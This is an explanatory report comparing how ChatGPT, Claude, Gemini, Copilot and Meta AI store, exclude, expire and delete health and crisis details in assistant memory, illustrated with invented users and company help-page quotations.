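# Keeping health and crisis details out of AI assistants' memory: exclusion, expiry and user controls

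## How assistants remember, and how a bad week becomes a stored fact

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry what a person tells them from one conversation into later ones, an ability their makers call memory. The language model inside an assistant produces each reply from its training and the text the software supplies at that moment, called the context. The model does not retain chats, so another part of the software keeps text about the user and adds some of it to the context of later conversations.

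People ask assistants about symptoms, medicines and distress, sometimes their own. Companies and researchers have offered several safeguards for these details: rules that stop an assistant from storing health details unless the user asks, temporary chats that do not feed memory, entries that expire, and pages where users can read and delete what the system holds. Each safeguard applies to a particular data store at a particular moment, but the same detail can be in more than one store.

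### Three routes from one chat to the next

The simplest form of assistant memory is the memory entry, a short statement about the user such as "User is vegetarian". OpenAI introduced these in April 2024 as "saved memories". According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 post on the feature's history, ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied records that ChatGPT users had exported and donated, and traced each entry to a tool labelled "bio", which the model calls to write, change or delete a memory. They distinguish explicit saving, on the user's command, from implicit or automatic saving, where the system picks out something as useful for later. Nearly all the entries they found had been saved automatically.

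A memory summary is an overview of the user that a background process builds from past chats and continually rewrites. OpenAI began using one in April 2025. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes getting ChatGPT to print the summary it held. The summary had several headed sections. It gave the home town of Willison, a programmer, and the months in which the town had come up, and it included the line "avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". Drawing on an investigation by Johann Rehberger, Willison concluded that ChatGPT inserted this text into every new chat. That would explain why ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", Willison's home town, when asked only for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume.

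Willison could browse and delete the older notes but not the summary. OpenAI has since added a page where users can read and correct a version of the summary. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, that version may omit details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary". *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) distinguishes visible memory from internal memory, which users cannot inspect. Its tests of five assistants found that visible memory reveals less than the assistants store.

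The third route, chat-history reference, searches old chats for passages relevant to the present question, whether or not the assistant ever made a memory entry from them. Claude runs a search and adds the results to its context. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* treats this feature separately from stored memory. Google says Gemini works out from each prompt whether saved information or past chats could help. In ChatGPT, the summary and chat-history reference are harder to separate because OpenAI makes one from the other.

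ChatGPT can keep separate copies of the same fact, so removing one leaves the others. If a user deletes a chat, a saved memory made from it can remain. If the user deletes the saved memory, the words remain in the old chat, where ChatGPT can find them in a later search or when it rewrites the summary. Turning memory off deletes no chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from those chats if the user turns it on again. The option "Don't mention this again" is weaker still, a form of suppression that reduces references to a fact but leaves the source in place. To clear a single fact, OpenAI tells users to remove it from the summary, the saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps.

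Claude has much the same structure, with one switch for stored topics and another for searching past chats, and its entries remain after the chats they came from are gone. In 2026 OpenAI moved from a list of entries towards a summary. Anthropic moved most Claude users from a summary that Claude rewrote every 24 hours to a list of topics that it writes during the chat. Because of these changes, what a user learned about either product a year ago may now be wrong.

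### Ruth's bad week

In an invented example, Ruth's partner leaves her in March. Late one night she tells an assistant that she has had two panic attacks since Monday and cannot sleep this week, and asks whether over-the-counter sleeping pills are safe for more than a few nights. The assistant answers sensibly, but it also stores an entry: "User has an anxiety disorder and insomnia and takes sleeping pills." In September, when she is sleeping well, Ruth asks the same assistant whether to accept a promotion to lead a team of twelve. The assistant dwells on the workload and leans towards advising her to stay in her current role. Ruth has not mentioned anxiety in months, and she may never connect this advice with what she said that night.

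Ruth reported panic attacks and asked about pills, but the system recorded a diagnosis and wrote that she was taking the pills. These additions are health inferences, conclusions that the system draws beyond what the user stated. Another system might have inferred something more serious, since a breakup, sleeplessness and a question about pills can also point to a risk of suicide. That inference would be wrong about Ruth but right about some other people who send the same message, so a ban on all inference would cause systems to miss some people at risk.

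A system can infer a condition that the user never stated. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. One participant, who is blind, believed that ChatGPT had worked this out from uploaded material. Systems can also infer character traits. Dash and colleagues give the example of an entry recording that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions", which could easily tilt an answer about a promotion.

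Ruth's entry also lost its dates, so a passing state tied to circumstances ("cannot sleep this week") became a lasting trait ("has insomnia"). Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, report this change in the saved ChatGPT memories of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In one example, with details disguised, a question about a temporary illness became "User experiences a persistent dry cough, a low-grade evening fever". They give examples of the change but do not count how often it occurs.

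Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to measure how much of what people express is passing. They took 5,001 posts by 1,667 Reddit users, three from each person in different forums, and used a language model to score every post on 26 psychological scales. They treat each score as a sum:

score = trait + state + measurement error

The trait part stays the same for one person across forums, and the state part belongs to that person in that forum. The share of the variation that comes from traits is then

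Var(trait) / [Var(trait) + Var(state) + Var(error)]

and with their main method it came to about 26%. The other 74% lay within persons. That is a ceiling for the share of states, because it includes the error, and the error may be large: the two methods they used to score the posts correlated at only 0.06 on average when they measured the same scale, although the overall shape of a post's profile agreed much better (0.71). The study gives good reason not to read a personality off one post. It gives weaker reason to think that three quarters of what people express is momentary.

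*Fortunate Recall* (2026), a design for managing how long memories stay active, has no separate category for passing emotion. It treats frustration about a deadline as information about the deadline and makes that topic more prominent, an effect that soon fades.

### Where a safeguard could act

Ruth's story offers five points for intervention.

1. Before sharing. Ruth could have opened a temporary chat, or asked about the pills in general terms and left herself out. Either would require her to think about data storage late at night and in distress.
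2. At writing. An exclusion rule could have stopped the entry, or a notice could have asked her about it first. The rule would have to recognize health information when it sees it, and the March chat would still sit in her history.
3. During storage. The entry could have expired. OpenAI describes its summary as updating itself when time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement about a past trip. But a trip has an end date, and a run of panic attacks does not come with one.
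4. At use. The system could have kept the entry and left it out of an answer about a promotion.
5. At review. Ruth could have found the entry on a memory page and corrected or deleted it, provided that she looked, that the page showed it, and that deletion reached every copy.

On the fourth point, *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), an interview study of AI companion users, argues that a user who lets an assistant keep a fact has not agreed to let it use that fact in every situation or mention it openly. An assistant can use a fact without mentioning it, in situations where the user would not want it used. This happened to Ruth, whose assistant relied on the entry in its reply but never mentioned it. If it had said "given your anxiety", she could at least have objected.

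### Privacy, and being treated as one's worst moment

Privacy is one reason for such safeguards. A memory entry is quicker to read than the chat behind it, and Zaman and Hoque point out that memory puts together details from many separate conversations, such as a diagnosis, an age and a location. A data leak, a stolen account or a shared family device can then expose them all at once.

But Ruth told the assistant willingly, so secrecy does not cover everything that might bother her. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy fails when information flows against the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Taheri and colleagues define a flow by five terms: the type of information, the sender, the recipient, the subject, and the transmission principle, meaning the conditions under which the information moves. A patient tells a doctor about panic attacks to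 get treatment, and the same fact breaks the norm if it reaches an employer. In Ruth's case, only the transmission principle changes between March and September, from "for this question" to "for any question". The theory is difficult to apply because the norms for talking to an assistant are still unsettled. Zaman and Hoque assume that people who describe a symptom expect it to stay within that chat, but they could not check this because they worked from logs, not interviews. Taheri and colleagues did ask their participants, and more than half were glad to have such facts carried over.

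The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all personal data, and its Article 9(1) gives extra protection to special categories, including data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sex life. A company may process these only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent. "User has an anxiety disorder" plainly belongs in a special category, but "User doubts herself since her partner left" may not, though Ruth might mind that entry more. Dash and colleagues found this limit when they applied the GDPR's definitions to ChatGPT memories, and they added a second scheme, from psychology, that sorts entries by the emotions, desires, intentions and beliefs in them. The legal category also doesn't depend on how long a condition lasts, so a lifelong diagnosis and one night's panic are classed the same way.

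The second reason for safeguards is that Ruth gets advice suited to her worst week, even if no one else ever reads the entry. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harm from stored memories, calls this failure "Historical Label Fixation", in which the assistant treats an early, tentative impression as a stable diagnosis although the present symptoms differ. In milder cases, stored distress makes a reply unhelpful or unpleasant. In one case from *PersistBench* (2026), another test set, a user who once nearly drowned and fears deep water asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration. The reply warns about the phobia and recommends no films. Guo and colleagues tested models with a user who has just finished an exam and wants to celebrate. One model suggested setting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about "possibly failing", and so brought both up again. These constructed cases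 show that the failure can happen, but not how often it does.

In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks preceded by a short self-description about a job and hobbies, and in one version added the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Adding that sentence lowered the average score on harmless tasks from 55.7% to 51.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and from 50.7% to 44.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, while GPT-5 mini's score hardly changed. The effects were modest, and not all of them remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The self-description alone had already lowered the first two models' scores by more than the extra sentence did, so part of the loss seems to come from including any personal text. The sentence was in the prompt rather than a memory store, but a stored entry also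 reaches the model as text in its context, so the result is relevant to memory too.

### The case for remembering

Taking a condition into account does not always make an answer worse. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study of AI advice for autistic users, disclosing autism systematically changed the advice, and participants disagreed about whether the change was harmful bias or helpful personalization. If Ruth had lived with panic disorder for ten years, she might well want the assistant to consider it when advising her about the promotion.

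Some health facts are clearly worth remembering. A person with an allergy wants every recipe to respect it, even when they ask in a hurry and don't mention it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy in weekly meal planning. Claude leaves health out of memory by default, but users can switch it on if "those are the topics you're tired of re-explaining". The case is stronger for chronic illness because it affects so many requests, such as what to eat, how far to walk on holiday, which exercises to try and which medicines to ask a doctor about. Without memory, the person has to explain the illness every time. One of Taheri's blind participants described the same burden as having to "keep reminding ChatGPT that I can't see".

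Continuity can matter in mental health too, since a person who has described a crisis may not want to start again. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), on long-term AI support, distinguishes keeping a disclosure from giving support that fits the moment, and an assistant can do the first without the second. That is roughly what went wrong for Ruth in September. Her panic attacks and a stranger's gluten allergy are both health information, so a rule based on category has to keep both or drop both, even though they differ in how long each stays true and which later questions each is relevant to.

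## What companies say their assistants will not store about health

Companies have mostly written their rules by category. The rules appear in product announcements, help pages and privacy notices, which are good evidence of what a company intends, or at least of what it wants users to expect, but poor evidence of how the product behaves. Some companies write that they "trained" or "designed" an assistant not to do something, or that it "aims to avoid" doing it. These phrases describe an effort that may sometimes fail. Others write that an assistant "does not store" health topics, which is a claim about results that a help page cannot establish.

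Companies also edit help pages without announcing it, so a quotation from one is reliable only for the day someone saved the page. If a sentence later disappears, the company may have stopped the practice it described, moved the sentence to another page or shortened the text.

### OpenAI's changing sentence

When OpenAI first tested memory in February 2024, it wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked. The word "proactively" limits the rule to automatic saving, which leaves a user free to type "remember that I have asthma". At the time, ChatGPT carried little between chats apart from saved memories and the instructions that users wrote themselves, so a rule about saving memories covered nearly everything.

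Almost two years later, OpenAI's memory FAQ had much the same rule. In a screenshot that Dash and colleagues took on 23 January 2026, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save such details unprompted and was still improving how the model handled them. OpenAI also asked users not to enter anything they would not want remembered, which suggests that it did not expect the exclusion to catch everything.

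By then ChatGPT's memory had changed, though the rule had not. Since April 2025 ChatGPT had also drawn on the memory summary, which a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming writes without the user asking it to remember anything. For a year dreaming only supplemented the saved memories, because it was not good enough to work alone. In June 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a rebuilt version as the basis of ChatGPT's memory, first to paying users in the United States. The computing power needed for dreaming had fallen roughly fivefold, which made it practical to offer it to free users as well.

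OpenAI evaluates dreaming on three abilities: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences, and staying correct as time passes. A model scores well by recalling facts about the user and applying them. OpenAI reports no test of whether the model leaves out facts it should not keep, and its post on dreaming mentions no exclusion for health. The 2024 rule is also hard to apply to dreaming. Its word "proactively" distinguished entries that ChatGPT wrote without being asked from entries that a user requested, but dreaming writes everything without being asked, so the rule would have to become a filter on what dreaming may include.

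OpenAI's staff have also presented remembered health details as a benefit. In Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you*, from July 2025, the company's personalization lead, Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, described asking ChatGPT which vaccinations to get before a trip. A nurse had suggested four. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of lab results that Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. Some users would lose this kind of help under a strict exclusion, though the anecdote does not show that ChatGPT broke the rule, since Wadsworth Kaplan may have asked it to keep the results.

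Between 23 January and late June 2026, OpenAI replaced the sentence in its FAQ. Garimella reports in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that by late June the FAQ told users that sensitive information may appear in memory if they share it. The late October 2026 version has the same message. OpenAI now leaves it to users, rather than the model, to keep health details out of memory, and advises them to review their memory settings or use a temporary chat.

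OpenAI's definition of a saved memory has also changed. In September 2026, Zaman and Hoque read the company's revised help page as still requiring users to type something like "remember that" to save a memory. In the October version, OpenAI defines saved memories as details that the user asks ChatGPT to remember or that ChatGPT "saves as useful context".

OpenAI may not have dropped its aim. In September 2026, *Your Year with ChatGPT*, its help page for a yearly recap, still said that ChatGPT is "trained not to proactively remember" health details unless asked. That sentence could be outdated, since the text around it describes individual saved memories and does not mention dreaming.

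*Health in ChatGPT*, the help page for OpenAI's current health feature, gives an example that seems to conflict with the exclusion. A user mentions trying to improve their sleep because they start work early, and ChatGPT can keep that goal in mind in later chats about sleep or daily routine without being asked to remember it. Either OpenAI does not count a sleep goal as a health detail, or the exclusion does not apply to these conversations. OpenAI may still train ChatGPT to leave health details out of memory, but it no longer states the exclusion on the page where a user would look for it.

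### Claude's setting for sensitive topics

The older version of Claude's memory focused on work-related context, which mostly left out health. The version Anthropic announced on 25 August 2026 also remembers the people and places in a user's life, but it has an explicit exclusion. Anthropic writes that, by default, Claude does not store topics related to health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity "and other similar areas".

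A user can lift the exclusion with a setting called "Include sensitive topics in memory". The first time Claude declines to save something because the topic is sensitive, a one-time notice offers the setting. Once it is on, Claude saves such topics automatically and shows a notice each time so that the user can review what it saved. Claude does not go back and save earlier disclosures. If the user turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has stored. Older versions of the mobile app cannot show the notice, so Claude does not save sensitive items there, according to Anthropic. Claude never stores government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request, but this ban does not cover health.

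A user therefore asks Claude to remember sensitive details by changing a setting, whereas in ChatGPT they asked by typing a sentence. A setting is a clearer form of consent, but this one covers every sensitive category at once. A person who wants Claude to remember a gluten allergy also has to let it save details about panic attacks, religion and politics, and then catch unwanted entries from the notices. The one-time offer could also come at an awkward time. Ruth might well have received it on her bad night in March, because that was when she first said something sensitive.

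The exclusion covers what Claude writes to its list of topics. Anthropic does not state a similar exclusion for the separate search of past chats, which is on by default for paying users. If Ruth asked in September to pick up an earlier discussion of stress, the search could return what she wrote about her panic attacks.

Several limits narrow this gap. Anthropic describes search as something the user prompts, and Claude shows the search as a step in the chat, so search is less likely than a stored entry to influence an unrelated answer without the user noticing. Free users do not have the feature, and it does not cover incognito chats.

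### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google has no comparable exclusion for Gemini. As of October 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that when Memory is on, Gemini "may use sensitive info that you provided in your chats" to personalize its replies. Google directs users who do not want this to temporary chats. In the EU and UK, Google names consent as its legal basis for Memory, so a single choice covers both Memory and its use of sensitive details.

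Google's rule on health covers what Gemini infers. In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. Woodward (2026) wrote in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini aims to avoid "proactive assumptions about sensitive data like your health", but will discuss health if the user asks. In Ruth's case, such a rule would apply to the invented anxiety disorder but not to the panic attacks she had reported herself.

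The errors Google admits suggest that even this narrower aim is hard to meet. Venkatachary (2026) writes in *Building Personal Intelligence* that the system can attribute a relative's interests to the user, treat a purchase record as proof that the user kept and used the item, miss a divorce or a death, and overlook corrections. The examples involve concert tickets, a returned book and a steakhouse rather than health, but the same mistakes with a pharmacy receipt could lead the system to attribute a parent's prescription to the user.

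Of the five companies, Microsoft has published the broadest rule. In the privacy FAQ for its consumer assistant Copilot, Microsoft says that Copilot does not remember "demographic or other sensitive data". It adds that Copilot is designed not to personalize replies based on health-related information, and that filters remove sensitive content from past conversations even when personalization is on. Unlike Anthropic's rule, Microsoft's applies both when the assistant writes a memory and when it uses old chats. The rule does not stop Microsoft from keeping the chats, and Microsoft advises users not to enter health details they would not want it to use.

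In December 2025 Microsoft wrote that Copilot would "never" personalize on such topics, regardless of the user's settings. By August 2026 the FAQ included an exception for Copilot Health, an optional feature for health questions.

Microsoft then released a new Copilot app on 18 August 2026, and now refers people to the old FAQ only if they have not updated. On the new app's privacy-controls page, Microsoft describes a memory for things like communication style, favorite topics and goals, and says personalized advertising may use saved memories. It mentions no health exclusion there, but the page links to another article about how memory works, so the omission is only weak evidence that Microsoft has dropped the rule. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, Microsoft describes automatic saving and inferences from chat history, also without mentioning a health exclusion.

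Meta is the least specific. Meta AI can save relevant details on its own, but Meta writes that details involving "certain topics", which it does not name, may require an explicit request. Health is a likely candidate, but users have no way to tell. Meta AI also remembers details across accounts linked in Meta's Accounts Center, so an unwanted entry could carry over from one account to another.

### Separate spaces for health

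Another approach is to let an assistant remember health details but store them separately. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced a dedicated part of ChatGPT where users could discuss health and connect medical records. According to *What is ChatGPT Health?*, an OpenAI help page from the first half of 2026, Health could use context from ordinary chats when useful, but health information and memories would "never flow back" into those chats. If Ruth had asked about sleeping pills in Health, the assistant could not have used that memory when she asked about the promotion in an ordinary chat.

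By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running two systems for health conversations. Its *Health Privacy Notice* of 29 June 2026 covers ChatGPT Health, which had its own memory, and the newer Connect Health, whose conversations followed the main memory settings. On 23 July, OpenAI gave up the separate ChatGPT Health space. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that among people with access to that space, more than 70% of health-related conversations had taken place outside it.

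OpenAI used that figure to justify the change, and it comes from a limited group of early users. Still, it shows a real weakness. A separate space protects only what people say inside it, and health questions often come up in the middle of something else, as in Ruth's message, which began with her partner leaving.

Under the new design, a user connects health records once, and ChatGPT can then draw on them in any conversation, subject to permission. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from the synced records, but it can create ordinary memories from conversations that use health data. For example, if a user discusses a lab result in a chat, ChatGPT can create a memory from that discussion.

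The default permission has also loosened. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before it used connected records. OpenAI writes that since September 2026, new connections have started at "Allow low-risk actions". That option is listed above "Allow read actions", so it presumably lets ChatGPT read the records without asking each time. People who used the first version still have their old chats in a project with separate memories. Others can get a similar separation by creating a project with project-only memory turned on.

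Microsoft still keeps health information separate from other chats, a practice OpenAI abandoned. According to Microsoft's *About Copilot Health*, users can read and edit their health profile, Microsoft stores the data apart from other Copilot conversations, and health chats do not reach general Copilot. When people start using Copilot Health, however, they can let it review their earlier Copilot conversations once and choose what to add to the profile. The feature is a preview for adult Microsoft 365 subscribers in the United States, so most Copilot users depend on the general rule.

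### The rules side by side

The table lists what each company has published. The Copilot row covers the older app and includes Copilot Health only as a way of asking.

| Assistant | Default for health details | Categories named | Inferences covered? | Crisis named? | What counts as asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Can enter memory if the user shares them; the older exclusion survives on a page about another feature | Health, in the older rule | Not mentioned | No | An explicit request, under the older rule |
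| Claude (Anthropic) | Not stored as memory topics | Health, race, ethnicity, religion, politics, gender identity, "similar areas" | Not mentioned | No | Turning on one setting for all sensitive topics |
| Gemini (Google) | May be used for personalization when Memory is on | Health, as an example of sensitive data | Yes, in the January 2026 statement on connected apps | No | No request needed; for data in connected apps, raising the subject |
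| Copilot, older app (Microsoft) | Not remembered or used for personalization | Health, age, gender, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation, politics | Not mentioned | No | Choosing to use Copilot Health |
| Meta AI (Meta) | Automatic saving, except that "certain topics" may need a request | None | Not mentioned | No, though "unsafe" details cannot be saved | An explicit request |

None of the companies names suicidal thoughts, self-harm or abuse in its rule on memory. Meta's ban on details that are "unsafe in nature" might cover some of these, but it could equally refer to dangerous instructions. OpenAI mentions "high-risk situations", but it does so to allow a limited use of context for safety, which continues when the user turns memory off.

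### Distress without a diagnosis, and health by implication

Suppose Ruth had left out the panic attacks and the pills and written only that her partner had gone and she kept crying at her desk. She would have named no illness, symptom or treatment. Readers would disagree about whether the message concerned mental health or only relationships and work, and none of the five companies publishes a definition that would settle it. Claude's ordinary memory includes the people in a user's life, so "User's partner left in March" looks like a permitted entry, even though it could push the advice about the promotion in the same direction as the anxiety entry did.

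A broader category would catch this message, but most personal conversations contain some worry or sadness, and an assistant that stored none of them would remember little about a person's life beyond work and hobbies. Even a broad reading of "health" would miss some crises. Someone who mentions moving out because a partner hits them has disclosed a danger that need not involve illness. Anthropic explicitly protects immigration status and criminal history, but not disclosures of violence by a partner.

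Implied health facts are harder still to exclude. Consider three invented entries: "User stopped drinking in March", "User keeps every second Thursday morning free" and "User wants recipes without grapefruit". Each could pass a check for health information, but together they might suggest that the user is receiving treatment, since grapefruit interferes with a number of medicines. In OpenAI's demonstration of dreaming, ChatGPT plans a trip for a user whose remembered needs include strong air conditioning for sleep and who dislikes cramped seating when eating alone. These may be plain preferences, or they could come from a medical condition or anxiety, and a filter could not distinguish between these possibilities from the wording.

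A rule against storing health details applies when an assistant saves a memory, but the assistant may infer something about a user's health months later by reading several harmless entries together. Google's aim of avoiding assumptions covers these later inferences but does not restrict the storage of health details. Anthropic's rule restricts storage but does not cover later inferences. Microsoft's older FAQ describes safeguards at both stages, but its filter still has to recognize sensitive details that nobody has labelled.

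The wording also leaves out other people's health, if read literally, because OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to "your" health. If a man asks every week about his mother's dementia medication, either assistant could store the fact that she has dementia. If the system then confused two family members, the error Venkatachary describes, it could record the dementia as his.

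## Temporary chats, memory pages and deletion as the companies describe them

OpenAI and Google now leave it to users to keep sensitive subjects out of memory. Users can open a temporary chat before a conversation, or afterwards find what the assistant remembers and delete it. The companies' help pages describe these controls in detail, which matters because controls with similar names do different things in different products.

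### Temporary chats in three products

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer a type of chat that adds nothing to memory while it lasts, and none of the three companies trains its models on these chats. The products differ in whether the assistant can use existing memories during the chat and in what happens to the text afterwards.

In 2024 OpenAI presented temporary chat as a way to talk to ChatGPT without memory. It now has two versions, and the user chooses one before sending the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. In an Unpersonalized chat, ChatGPT does not use memories, custom instructions or plugins, while in a Personalized chat it can use all of them. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, found the new menu on a free account in Germany on 29 August 2026. Someone who knows only the earlier meaning of "temporary" could choose Personalized and unexpectedly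 get an answer shaped by saved memories.

OpenAI may keep a copy of either kind of temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. The user can also save the chat, which turns it into a regular one. If Memory is on, ChatGPT may then use the whole conversation to personalize later answers, even if the chat began as Unpersonalized. If Ruth had asked about sleeping pills in a temporary chat and saved it to reread the advice in the morning, her panic attacks would have been available to memory.

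According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, Claude's incognito chats neither use existing memory nor add to it, and users cannot save, convert or reopen them. Claude can still read the preferences in a user's profile during these chats, including any mention of bipolar disorder. Anthropic keeps the text for 30 days, or longer if a business customer has set a longer period. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a limit of two years for chats that automated systems flag as breaking its usage policy, and lists no exception for incognito chats.

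Claude users can also switch memory off for a single chat. Claude then doesn't use its saved memories or add new ones, but the chat stays in the user's history, where a search from another conversation can find it. In Ruth's case, this would have prevented the entry about an anxiety disorder, but a later search could still have found the March conversation.

Google keeps temporary chats for the shortest time, storing them with the user's account for 72 hours. It uses the last 24 hours of the chat as context for replies. According to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*, Gemini gives no personalized responses in these chats and cannot use most connected apps, and users lose access to a chat when they leave it. Google says human reviewers may help it use temporary chats to protect its users and the public, and it generally keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. If that rule applies to temporary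 chats, Google may keep a few of them much longer than 72 hours.

| Mode | Uses existing memory? | Adds to memory? | How long the company normally keeps the text | Can the user keep the chat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary, Personalized | Yes | Not while temporary | Up to 30 days | Yes, as a regular chat that memory can use |
| ChatGPT temporary, Unpersonalized | No | Not while temporary | Up to 30 days | Yes, as a regular chat that memory can use |
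| Claude incognito | No, but Claude reads profile preferences | No | 30 days, or longer for some businesses | No |
| Claude with memory off for one chat | No | No | As long as any other saved chat | Yes, and searches from other chats can find it |
| Gemini temporary | No | No | 72 hours | No |

An employer may be able to read temporary chats on a work account. Owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise accounts can export their members' incognito chats. OpenAI makes temporary chats available to eligible Enterprise customers for 30 days through a compliance tool. Google extended temporary chats to work accounts in 2026, and its *Temporary chats and conversation deletion control for Gemini* (2026) states that an organization's own retention rules always take priority. If an employee asks about panic attacks in a temporary chat at work, the question may still end up in the employer's records, even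 though it stays out of the assistant's memory.

### Choosing before the subject comes up

In ChatGPT and Claude, users have to choose a temporary chat before they send the first message. But a user might ask for help with an email to a manager about missed deadlines and, six messages later, describe panic attacks. None of the three companies describes a way to make an ordinary chat temporary at that point. ChatGPT does let users turn a temporary chat into a regular one, which removes the protection.

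This user could start again in a temporary chat, but they would have to explain everything a second time, which is a lot to ask of someone in distress. They could also carry on and delete any saved details later. Claude saves topics as the user chats, so an entry may exist before the conversation ends. Claude excludes health from memory by default, which should prevent an entry about the panic attacks, but perhaps not one about trouble with the manager.

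OpenAI says that messages sent while a ChatGPT chat is locked do not personalize regular chats, so a user who locked the conversation at the sixth message would protect the messages that followed. But locking does not remove anything ChatGPT had already remembered, and if the user later unlocks the chat permanently, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation.

A cautious person could use a temporary chat for everything, but would lose the record and the benefits of memory. Some people want the record most when the subject is serious, for example to show a doctor what they wrote about their symptoms. They would have to copy the text elsewhere before closing the chat, as Anthropic advises for anything important.

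Temporary chats can be easier to use well when the problem is an old entry. In September, Ruth knew before she typed anything that she would ask about a promotion. An Unpersonalized chat, or a Claude chat with memory off, would have given her an answer without the entry from March, but to think of using one she would have had to suspect that the entry existed.

### Memory pages, and three ways to make an assistant forget

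Ruth could find the entry in ChatGPT by reading the memory summary or asking what it remembers about her. In the summary, she can type a correction or highlight a passage to correct. Under some answers she may also see a Sources panel, which lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files or emails that contributed to the reply. From there she can open a source, mark it as not relevant, or delete the saved memory or chat.

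The panel may be the most useful of these controls for someone in Ruth's position because it appears next to the answer that the old information influenced. It could have linked the advice about the promotion to the night in March. However, OpenAI warns that the panel may not show every factor that shaped a response, so anxiety could have played a part even if the panel doesn't mention it.

Anthropic lists what Claude remembers under separate topics. The user can open each topic to read, edit or delete it, and a correction applies to every later conversation. When Claude searches past chats, it cites them with links to the originals and an option to delete them.

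Gemini has a memory summary that users can edit, and a separate list of things they have asked it to save. Gemini may label an answer as drawing on "Previous chats", but Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* warns that the label is sometimes wrong.

A user who finds an unwanted detail can delete it, suppress it or switch memory off. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" only suppresses it. For Ruth, that might be worse than doing nothing, because if the assistant stopped mentioning her anxiety but still took it into account, she would find this harder to notice.

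Switching memory off has different effects in different products. In Claude, "Pause" keeps the stored topics but stops Claude from using them or adding to them, while "Reset" permanently deletes all of them, including those in projects. If a user pauses memory during a bad month and turns it on again later, Claude does not add that month's conversations to memory. ChatGPT's switch does not keep such conversations out of memory in this way, though someone who has used both products could easily assume it does.

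Some ChatGPT users have separate switches for saved memories and chat history. If they turn off the chat history switch, OpenAI schedules the information ChatGPT drew from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but keeps the chats themselves and the saved memories.

The products also differ in what happens to memory when a user deletes a chat. According to an August 2026 version of Anthropic's help page, deleting a conversation in Claude's older design removed its contents from the memory summary within 24 hours. The new list of topics is easier to read and correct than that summary, but users who still rely on deleting a chat to clear it from memory will now leave its entry in the list.

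Google says users can stop Gemini from personalizing with information from a past chat by deleting that chat. Gemini deletes chats automatically after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit. Neither kind of deletion removes copies that human reviewers have already seen. Google disconnects those copies from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years.

### Clearing one diagnosis from ChatGPT

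Tomas, another invented user, learns in May that he has epilepsy and asks ChatGPT whether he can still drive. ChatGPT saves the entry "User has epilepsy" and adds the diagnosis to his memory summary. His clinic has also sent an appointment letter to the Gmail account he has connected to ChatGPT. In October he decides he wants ChatGPT to have no record of the diagnosis.

The table is based on OpenAI's memory page and *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The last two rows apply only if Tomas also uploaded a copy of the letter or wrote about epilepsy in his custom instructions.

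| Where the diagnosis is | What Tomas has to do | Delay that OpenAI states |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | Delete the entry | OpenAI may keep logs of it for up to 30 days for safety and debugging |
| The May chat, and any other regular or archived chat that mentions it | Delete each chat | The chat leaves his account view at once; OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions |
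| Memory summary | Delete the item | Updates "can take time"; no figure |
| Email from the clinic | Delete the email in Gmail, or disconnect Gmail from ChatGPT | None stated |
| Uploaded letter | Delete the file from Library, ChatGPT's file store | None stated for personal accounts |
| Custom instructions | Edit them | None stated |

Finding all the chats is probably the hardest part. Suppose that in July Tomas asked for holiday ideas, and ChatGPT used the entry to suggest places near a hospital "given your epilepsy". That reply is another copy of the diagnosis, in a chat he remembers as being about holidays. To find it, he would have to search his history for "epilepsy", and perhaps for "seizure" and the names of his medicines.

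If Tomas disconnects Gmail, ChatGPT can no longer access the clinic's letter, but past conversations that used it stay as they were. Deleting the email from Gmail may not take effect immediately either. OpenAI doesn't say how long this takes, but Google says that such a change may not affect Gemini's answers until days later.

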